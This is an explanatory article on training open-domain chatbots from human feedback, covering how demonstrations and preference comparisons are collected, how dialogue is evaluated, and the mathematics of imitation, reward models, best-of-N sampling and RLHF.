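# Demonstrations and Preference Comparisons as Human Feedback for Open-Domain Dialogue

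## Open-domain dialogue, two kinds of human feedback, and how results are measured

Open-domain dialogue is conversation with a computer program on any topic, such as films, pets or a bad day at work. Unlike a flight-booking system, which succeeds when it books the flight, an open-domain chatbot has no fixed task that defines success. Developers usually build these chatbots by first training a large neural network on a large amount of human-written text, often social media comments, and then adjusting it with feedback on its replies. People can give that feedback by showing the model what to say (a demonstration) or by saying which of several replies they prefer (a comparison). In 2022, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu collected both kinds of feedback in a single annotation step, in a project named Diamante.

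### From probabilities to replies

A dialogue model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, x, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it repeats this after each new token. The probability of a whole reply y with T tokens is the product of the steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and y_{<t} for the tokens already in the reply. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, describe the standard way to train such a model, which they used for Facebook's BlenderBot. They took replies that people had really written and minimised the negative log-likelihood,

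$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives the human reply a high probability. The same loss serves in both stages and only the data change. Further training on a smaller set of example replies goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

The developer also chooses a decoding method, which turns the model's token probabilities into a reply. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. Sampling draws tokens at random, often from only the k most probable ones (top-k sampling).

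BlenderBot's first training stage used 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Models trained this way mostly stay on topic, but people find them dull to talk to. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022) offer two reasons in *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (the Diamante paper). First, the comments come from public group discussions, which differ from private conversations between two people. Second, the most probable reply reflects the training data as a whole, which may not match what people like to read.

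To illustrate the second reason with made-up numbers, suppose 1,000 people have answered posts about a shedding cat. Sixty wrote "same here", and 500 gave useful advice in 500 different wordings. A model that fits these counts gives "same here" a probability of 6% and each piece of advice 0.1%. A search for the single most probable reply returns "same here", although advice was over eight times as common. Longer replies are at a further disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number no greater than one.

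Roller and colleagues showed that decoding can strongly affect which chatbot people prefer. They left a BlenderBot model with 2.7 billion parameters unchanged but prevented it from ending a reply before 20 tokens. Raters who compared conversations from the two versions preferred the one with the minimum length by 83% to 17%. Both versions had the same network and therefore the same loss on human replies, so the loss could not have predicted the raters' preference.

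There is also no answer key to check replies against. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share hardly any words. Automatic scores that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer therefore track human judgement poorly. Human annotators also have difficulty judging replies. In the pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), they could not consistently rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each reply to an open-ended query in order to study the spread of ratings as well as the average.

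### Five kinds of feedback in one conversation

A user writes that their cat has been shedding everywhere since spring and asks what to do. The model drafts "All cats shed in spring." A better reply might be "Try brushing it every day. Is it long-haired?" People can react to the draft in several ways, and each produces a different kind of training data.

| Kind of feedback | What happens | What the developer can record |
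|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An annotator writes the brushing reply, edits the draft into it, or approves it as it stands | A reply to imitate |
| Comparison | An annotator sees both replies and picks the brushing one | Brushing reply better than draft |
| Implied comparison | An annotator rewrites the draft, and nobody asks which version is better | Brushing reply presumably better than draft |
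| Rating | An annotator sees only the draft and gives it two stars out of five | A score for one reply |
| Behavioural signal | The user presses the button for a new reply, or closes the app | An action that may reflect a judgement |

The literature often calls demonstrations "explicit" and some preferences "implicit", as Lu and colleagues do. Their demonstrations are explicit because the annotators set out to produce the reply that the model should give. The researchers inferred the preferences, which are therefore implicit, on the assumption that an annotator who sees the drafts and still writes something else presumably thinks the new reply is better.

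The labels describe how feedback is collected. Preferences need not be implicit, and developers often ask for them directly. One act can also produce several records. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) had people chat with two models at once and tick every acceptable reply. In one version of the task, a person who ticked neither had to write a better reply. Each tick is a yes-or-no rating, the new reply is a demonstration, and the implied preference for it over each rejected reply gives two comparisons.

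### Engagingness, engagement and alignment

Engagingness is a rater's stated willingness to keep talking with a system. Li and colleagues measure it with the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Engagement is how long users actually talk and how often they come back. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, suggest that conversation time and retention can stand in for engagingness once a system has real users. These measures are a reasonable rough guide, but they can be higher for a worse system. For example, a cat owner who gets good advice at once may thank the bot and leave, while one who gets vague answers may ask three more times.

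Alignment here means following the user's intent, being honest and avoiding harm, and a chatbot can be engaging without doing any of these. A warm, funny reply that recommends a worthless supplement for the user's cat might score very well when raters are asked whether they would keep talking to the chatbot. Imitation alone doesn't prevent such replies, because a model copies bad examples along with good ones. Roller and colleagues ran a classifier for unsafe language over replies in Reddit threads. It flagged 18.5% of the human replies and 17.8% of those from a small model trained on Reddit alone. Fine-tuning on cleaner conversations lowered the model's rate to 9.5%. The classifier makes mistakes, but the similar rates for people and the Reddit-trained model are what one would expect from likelihood training.

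Lu and colleagues score safety from 0 to 2, separately from engagingness. The safety score covers harmful, biased and misleading content together, so a reader cannot tell from a low score whether a reply was dangerous or merely false.

### The measuring tools

The oldest tool is the Likert score, a rating on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. A rater can score each reply or the whole conversation, for overall quality or for one property. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), for instance, has raters mark replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as "That's nice" in answer to "I love tennis".

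Scores are easy to collect, but one person's four may be another's three. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations between members of the public and a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. The users had rated how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% gave the top score. An expert reread 50 of the top-scoring conversations and gave 27 of them a lower score. The researchers also had experts compare conversations in pairs. When the users' scores differed by one point, the experts preferred the lower-scoring conversation 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by four points, they preferred it about 16% of the time.

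In ACUTE-Eval, the method of Li and colleagues, raters compare whole conversations in pairs instead of scoring them. The researchers collect conversations from model A and model B, show one of each side by side, and grey out the human speaker so that the rater attends to the models. The rater answers one question by choosing A or B and gives a reason. After many raters have judged many pairs, the researchers use a binomial test to check whether A's share of wins differs from half by more than chance would explain. Each rater also gets a control pair with an obvious answer, and the researchers discard the work of anyone who gets it wrong.

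The wording of the question seems to matter. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on a hand-picked pair of conversations for each task. Asking which speaker was interesting and which was boring produced 86.7% agreement, compared with 69.6% when they asked only which was more boring. With about 20 answers per wording, though, that gap is three or four people.

Whole conversations matter because some faults, most obviously repetition, appear only over time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), ratings of the model's replies fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of human-written replies rose slightly. The averages for overall quality did not differ significantly, so comparing only the averages would have missed the decline.

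Conversations for evaluation can come from human-bot chat, in which people talk with the model, or self-chat, in which the model plays both sides. Human-bot chat is realistic but slow, while self-chat costs almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that self-chat ranked six of their seven models in the same order as human-bot chat. The seventh, from Hugging Face, ranked fourth in human-bot chat but last in self-chat, because its self-chats soon degenerated. Roller and colleagues therefore used self-chat to choose among many variants and kept human-bot chat for the final test.

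A live A/B test measures engagement directly. The operator randomly assigns real users to one of two versions and compares how long they talk or how many return. These users want to talk to the system, whereas paid raters may not. But Smith and colleagues point out that outside groups can rarely repeat such a test, and that what users want from a product may differ from what the researchers set out to improve.

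### How well the human methods detect a difference

Smith and colleagues tested five methods on the same models. They compared a reference model, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, with three variants: one without the minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned. They assumed the reference model was the best of the four, so they considered a method more sensitive the more often the reference model won. The table shows the reference model's win rates when raters judged which system they would prefer to talk to.

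| Method | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole human-bot chats | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, whole self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One model at a time, rated each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model at a time, rated at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Raters notice differences in length when they compare two conversations side by side, but largely miss them when they see one model at a time. A model without fine-tuning gives replies that do not quite fit, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this is most obvious to someone who is in the middle of the conversation and can see a better reply. The turn-by-turn method's 93% is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped the opening turn and counted each conversation as one win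 or loss; a plain average over all turns gives 80%. They also found signs that raters who score a conversation at the end give more weight to its last few turns.

Liu and colleagues later objected that researchers seldom know in advance which model is better, and compared turn-by-turn methods on four models without that assumption. Rating one model at a time was the least sensitive of these methods. Forcing a choice between two replies needed 196 turns to detect a difference of 0.1 in win rate, against 667 turns when people could tick both or neither. However, a forced choice between equally good replies can show a difference where none exists. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 human-bot conversations and had raters mark specific behaviours in each reply, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. These yes-or-no labels distinguished particular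 strengths and weaknesses better than scores or pairwise choices did.

Results also depend on who does the judging. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) gave conversations from the same collection to students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The measured gaps between chatbots varied less across these groups with scores than with pairwise choices, which is an advantage of scores. Developers saw larger gaps than the other groups, but there were only three developers.

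The most useful recent addition concerns sample size. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many pairwise judgements a test needs for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one model wins a share p of the judgements that are not ties, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

Lee's formula requires 263 judgements for a model that wins 60% of the time and about 731 for one that wins 56%. Close contests are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' replies, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 votes lay within ten points of an even split. In the table above, BlenderBot beat its smaller version 56% of the time when raters compared whole human-bot chats. Smith and colleagues had an average of 324 judgements for each comparison of whole conversations, under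 half of what the formula requires, so the weak result for model size may be due as much to the number of raters as to the method.

Replacing human raters with language models would make large samples cheap. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) tested this on 200 spoken conversations about flight bookings. Human raters agreed with one another on 84.2% of pairs when they judged how well the caller's task went. The best AI judge matched the human majority on 64.7%, slightly less than the 65.0% achieved by always choosing the shorter call. In a separate test on conversations between strangers, two of the judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. All the judges were open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may well do better.

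## Demonstrations: how they are collected and what imitation learns

### Where demonstrations come from

Much of the chat data available around 2020 came from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, whom researchers pay by the task online. Roller and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot on four of these collections. In ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), each worker received a few sentences describing a character, and the pair tried to get to know each other. In Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), one worker described an emotional situation and the other listened sympathetically. Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000) added passages from the encyclopedia to the conversation, and Blended Skill Talk (76,000) mixed the three styles.

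Fine-tuning on these conversations helped a lot. When raters compared BlenderBot's chats with published chats from Meena, a Google chatbot, they preferred the version trained only on Reddit 53% of the time and the fine-tuned version 75% of the time. But the fine-tuned version won only 50% of the time without its minimum reply length, so the demonstrations don't explain all of the improvement. The model also often changed the subject instead of going deeper, and Roller and colleagues suspect it learned this from ConvAI2, where the workers do the same.

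A developer who wants more control can give annotators a message and ask them to write the ideal reply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 200 such answers themselves for *LIMA*. They kept to one tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it, and they describe the work as laborious.

Editing a draft should be quicker than writing a reply from scratch. In Blended Skill Talk, one of the two workers saw replies suggested by chatbots and could use or change them. One worker edited a suggestion about enjoying "doing that" after a hard day to say "a good gaming session" instead. Baidu's annotators also worked from model drafts. But drafts may also lower quality, since an editor can stop at the first version that is good enough.

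The cheapest demonstrations are messages that users send anyway. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a free game in which a person and a chatbot play characters in a medieval fantasy world. They treated each player's message as an example of what a good partner would say at that point, even when the chatbot's previous line was a mistake. More than 13,000 people played, and about 231,000 of their messages went into the training set. The only cost was advertising, which came to a fifth of the crowdsourcing price per utterance. Models predicted players' lines much better when their training data included such messages. Message for message, training on this data also did more to keep players in the game than training on crowdsourced data. Shuster and colleagues attribute this to its closer match with the chatbot's real conversations.

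A chatbot can learn by imitating a player because both have the same role. Users of an assistant have a different role from the assistant, so a model that imitated a cat owner's question about fur would learn to ask for advice rather than give it. Users can also demonstrate better replies by correcting the chatbot's, as they did for the FITS dataset.

### The self-feeding chatbot

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot they called "self-feeding" because it gathered its own training data, collecting ordinary messages and corrections while it talked. Its training started with PersonaChat, the dataset behind ConvAI2. To reply, it scored about 128,000 replies written by people and sent the one with the highest score.

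The system needed a way to detect its mistakes. Crowdworkers chatted with an early version and rated each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled ratings of 1 as dissatisfied and ratings of 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the classes distinct. They then trained a separate network on 1,000 of these examples to estimate satisfaction from the conversation, including the user's reaction. The reaction makes the task much easier, because people who receive a senseless reply often write something like "What are you talking about?"

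If the estimate was above 0.5, the system stored the user's message as a demonstration and continued the chat. If it was below, the chatbot sent "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", stored the answer and asked for a new topic. In one logged chat, a user asked about the last mistake the chatbot had made and received a reply about a toothpick business. The user objected, and when the chatbot asked what it should have said, the user wrote, "Told me about a recent mistake."

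That answer would make no sense as a reply, and neither would many others. In a sample of 200 corrections, 53% could have been used word for word as replies. Another 24.5% contained a usable reply inside a phrase such as "you could say", 14.5% were instructions and 8% listed several options. The researchers therefore trained the same network on a second task, predicting what correction a user would give, instead of adding the corrections to the replies that the chatbot imitates. They reasoned that predicting corrections takes many of the same language skills as replying.

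In the test, the chatbot had to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The columns show how many human-human examples it started with.

| Added during deployment | 20,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 user messages | 35.4% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
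| Both | 39.7% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The gain is large for a chatbot with little training data and shrinks as that data grows. For a chatbot trained on 20,000 human-human examples, the 120,000 new ones helped about as much as 40,000 more human-human examples. Among the new examples, 20,000 corrections helped roughly as much as 60,000 ordinary messages. Hancock and colleagues point out that each correction addresses a mistake the chatbot has made, whereas an ordinary message comes from a conversation that was already going well. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, they retrained the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 corrections, so that the second half addressed its newer mistakes. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Fresher ordinary messages made no difference.

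Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. When the researchers kept only replies with high estimated satisfaction, accuracy still fell to 22.7%. Good replies are hard to identify automatically because recognising them is what the chatbot is being trained to do.

The satisfaction estimate worked well, with an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mistakes caught. An alternative method, asking for help whenever the chatbot's top candidates had low or similar scores, reached only 0.56. This method caught 99% of mistakes, but 61% of its alarms were false. A chatbot that gives similar scores to "I love seafood" and "fish is gross" is uncertain between two acceptable replies.

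The users were paid crowdworkers, and real users may have less patience with a chatbot that apologises repeatedly. Picking one reply out of 20 is also very different from holding a conversation. With 10,000 candidates, the new data raised the best-trained chatbot's accuracy only from 2.5% to 2.8%, although many of the other candidates may also have been acceptable.

### What one training step does

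BlenderBot and LIMA learned from demonstrations by minimising the negative log-likelihood introduced earlier. In one training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates their average loss, works out how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

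where η is a small step size.

Suppose the annotator's reply to the cat owner starts with "Try", and the model gives "Try" a probability of 5%, "Brush" 10% and "All" 40%. The loss for this token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The network produces a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient for token k's score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y_t],$$

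where the last term is 1 for the annotator's token and 0 for all others. This gives −0.95 for "Try", +0.10 for "Brush" and +0.40 for "All". Since the step moves against the gradient, it raises "Try" and lowers the other two. "Brush" would have been a perfectly good start, but it goes down because the annotator didn't use it. The calculation then moves to the second token with "Try" already in place, whatever the model would have written itself.

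The model uses the same parameters in every conversation, so a training step on one demonstration also changes its replies to similar messages, and this is how it learns to answer messages whose exact wording was not in its training data.

### Ten answers to one message

Suppose ten annotators answer the cat owner. Six write reply A, "All cats shed in spring." Three write B, "Try brushing it every day." One writes C, "Brush it every day, or you'll soon have enough fur for a second cat. Is it long-haired?" If the model gives these replies probabilities a, b and c, its average loss is

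$$\mathcal{L} = -(0.6\ln a + 0.3\ln b + 0.1\ln c), \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot lower the loss, so 0.6/a, 0.3/b and 0.1/c must be equal. The only solution is a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so imitation converges on the annotators' proportions.

Suppose that all ten annotators would have preferred C if someone had shown them the three replies. This is quite plausible, since recognising a lively reply is easier than thinking of one. Training would still give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because nobody recorded the preference. A model that gave C a probability of 98% and the others 1% each would please all ten annotators, but its loss would be 4.15, compared with 0.90 for the trained model. With greedy search over whole replies, the model with the lower loss would give the dull reply, A, every time.

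Developers rarely collect ten answers to the same message. They usually collect one answer to each of many similar messages. A model trained on these answers averages across them, so it favours common replies in the same way.

As Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, it got worse at predicting held-out answers from the question site Stack Exchange, but its own replies got better, according to scores from ChatGPT. So they chose the final version by hand, using 50 test prompts.

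### What imitation leaves out

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the annotator's token. If the annotator wrote "brush it daily", the loss for the last word is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on "often" or "never". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, criticises imitation because the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym.

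Developers can add a penalty for unwanted text. Roller and colleagues did this for phrases that BlenderBot overused. In 100 conversations it produced "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human chat. Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a term to the loss for each unwanted token y_c,

$$-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

which grows as the token becomes more probable. The count fell to 60. Raters did not find the new version clearly more engaging, perhaps because in a single short chat they hardly notice the repetition. The method also needs some source of unwanted text. Here it was a count of overused phrases, but a draft that an annotator has rewritten could serve too, which turns the demonstration into a comparison.

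Imitation also works less well when a conversation differs from the training examples. During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues text that includes its own earlier replies. One odd reply creates a context unlike any in the examples, which makes the next reply more likely to be odd as well. If each reply had a 5% chance of permanently derailing the conversation, about 40% of conversations would be derailed after ten replies. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training methods by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning, in which a robot or game-playing program copies an expert and suffers from the same compounding errors.

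Messages from real users should help with this, because they show how a person continues after a chatbot makes a mistake. The fantasy game produced many such examples. Hancock and colleagues left out the messages in which users seemed annoyed, and found that including them lowered accuracy by about a point.

Finally, the quality of the model depends on the people it copies. In the summarisation study, the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries from a large model trained to imitate these demonstrations to the originals 43% of the time, while a perfect imitator would score 50%. A model a tenth of that size, which Stiennon and colleagues had trained further on people's comparisons, scored 61%, so the raters could evidently recognise summaries better than the demonstrations.

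Many developers now use models to write demonstrations. In the studies from 2023 to 2025 that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, researchers increasingly generated their training data with openly available models. This saves a lot of human effort, but the new model copies the weaknesses of the model that generated its data.

### The case for a few careful examples

A proponent of imitation could reply that most of these problems come from carelessly collected data. If a single skilled writer answered the cat owner and always wrote C, a model imitating that writer would learn to write C. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea with LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

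Besides their own 200 answers, they used 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. To be included, a Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, have a score of at least ten, contain between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and not use "I" or "my".

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the strongest model available. LIMA also beat a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than its quantity. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange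 answers raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve it.

The result most relevant to dialogue came from adding just 30 examples to LIMA's training data. None of the original 1,000 was a multi-turn conversation, and in six of ten test chats LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The researchers wrote ten dialogues, edited 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model from the start with these added. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. The new version was better in seven of the ten chats and tied in the other three. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be luck.

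Zhou and colleagues explain such results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They argue that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took replies from a fine-tuned chat model and checked, token by token, what the same model would have chosen before fine-tuning. The two versions agreed on the most probable token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the original's top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and came mainly near the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues then gave untuned models three well-written example answers and some general instructions in the prompt. On 1,000 test requests, the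 strongest of these models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than it might seem from the percentages. At each position the original model was given everything the chat model had written so far, so it was continuing a reply that had started well. A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal. "Cannot" was among the words that changed most often, and it may determine whether the user gets any help.

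The strongest objection comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and found that formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. They also trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. A pleasant style can evidently lead an AI judge to prefer wrong answers, at least in maths. On questions that require combining several facts, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

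This casts some doubt on LIMA's wins in side-by-side comparisons, although most of those judges were human. It matters more for the cat owner, who needs correct advice, than for casual chat, where a pleasant style is a large part of what users want.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, show that both sides can be correct. They measure how much information it takes to bring a model to a given level of performance, defined as the length of the shortest program that does so when it has access to the model:

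$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here T is the task, δ is the required score, and P_θ is a program P that can use the model's parameters θ. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

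Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to raise a model with 32 billion parameters to 72.2% on school maths problems. None of the untuned models they tested had scored above 29.6%. A program the size of a photograph raised the score to 78.4%, but much larger ones hardly improved on that. A smaller model kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A little information can therefore produce most of the improvement, as Zhou and colleagues claimed, while reaching the best performance can take far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and following instructions, which a computer can score automatically. Open-domain dialogue has no such score, so it is harder to tell when more demonstrations have stopped helping.

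## Comparisons: how they are collected and turned into better replies

### What the annotator sees

Annotators often find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons during live chats for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one and marked how strong the preference was. The chat then continued from the chosen reply, so one conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. They ended up with about 118,000 comparisons for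 helpfulness.

The voting site Chatbot Arena has a similar screen, but visitors don't know which two models they are comparing and can also press "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to give so many people a consistent grading standard. The "both are bad" button lets visitors reject two terrible replies, where a plain comparison would make them pick one as the winner.

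People often disagree about which reply is better. On about 320 of Anthropic's examples, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same person's preference can also change. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but we would expect 68% if each judgement had an 80% chance of matching the person's usual preference, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

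### From choices to scores

A developer who wants to use these choices for training usually turns them into scores. The standard way is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every reply y to a message x a hidden score r(x, y), and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

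If the three replies to the cat owner (the dull A, the useful B and the lively C) have scores of 0, 1 and 2, C beats A with probability 0.88. B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.73 each, because both gaps are one point.

Liu, Shi and Sun note that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. Annotators never compare a reply about cats with a reply about films, so equal scores for the two need not mean the same thing. A high score shows only that people prefer a reply to the alternatives, and the reply may still be bad.

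The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single shared score. Suppose six out of ten raters strongly prefer a joking reply and four strongly prefer a serious one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all ten raters could hardly tell the replies apart and 60% of their choices favoured the joke. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that predict a spread as well as an average score, which could help to distinguish the two cases.

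A reward model is a network that predicts these scores for new replies. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the layer that predicts the next token and adding one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons, where y_w is the reply that won, y_l the one that lost, and φ the reward model's parameters. If the model scores C two points above A and the annotator chose C, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose A, it is 2.13. A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and it pushes harder when the model was wrong: the gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. If annotators always preferred C, widening the gap would always reduce the loss, so scores of 0, 1 and 2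 imply some disagreement.

The gap between two replies' scores can be a good predictor of how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by score gap and checked how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, these rates closely matched the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Best-of-N: choosing from several drafts

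The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the chat model unchanged. The system samples N replies and sends the user the one with the highest score. If one reply in five is good and the scorer is perfect, the chance of getting a good reply is

$$1 - 0.8^N,$$

which is 20% for one sample, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. Bai and colleagues most often used sixteen samples when they collected replies this way. The drawback is that every message costs N times as much computing, plus the scoring.

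In the cat example, a model that imitates the ten annotators gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model samples four replies and a scorer correctly picks the best one, the user receives C 34% of the time. The user receives A only if all four samples are A, which happens 13% of the time.

### RLHF: training the model to score highly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, moves the extra computing from use to training. The chat model writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much the model can change in one update. The aim is to maximise

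$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over messages. Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, usually the one that has already learned from demonstrations. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

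which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π favours replies that π_ref rarely gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring reply every time. The penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of replies on which the reward model learned to judge.

The best possible solution has an exact formula:

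$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training cannot change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

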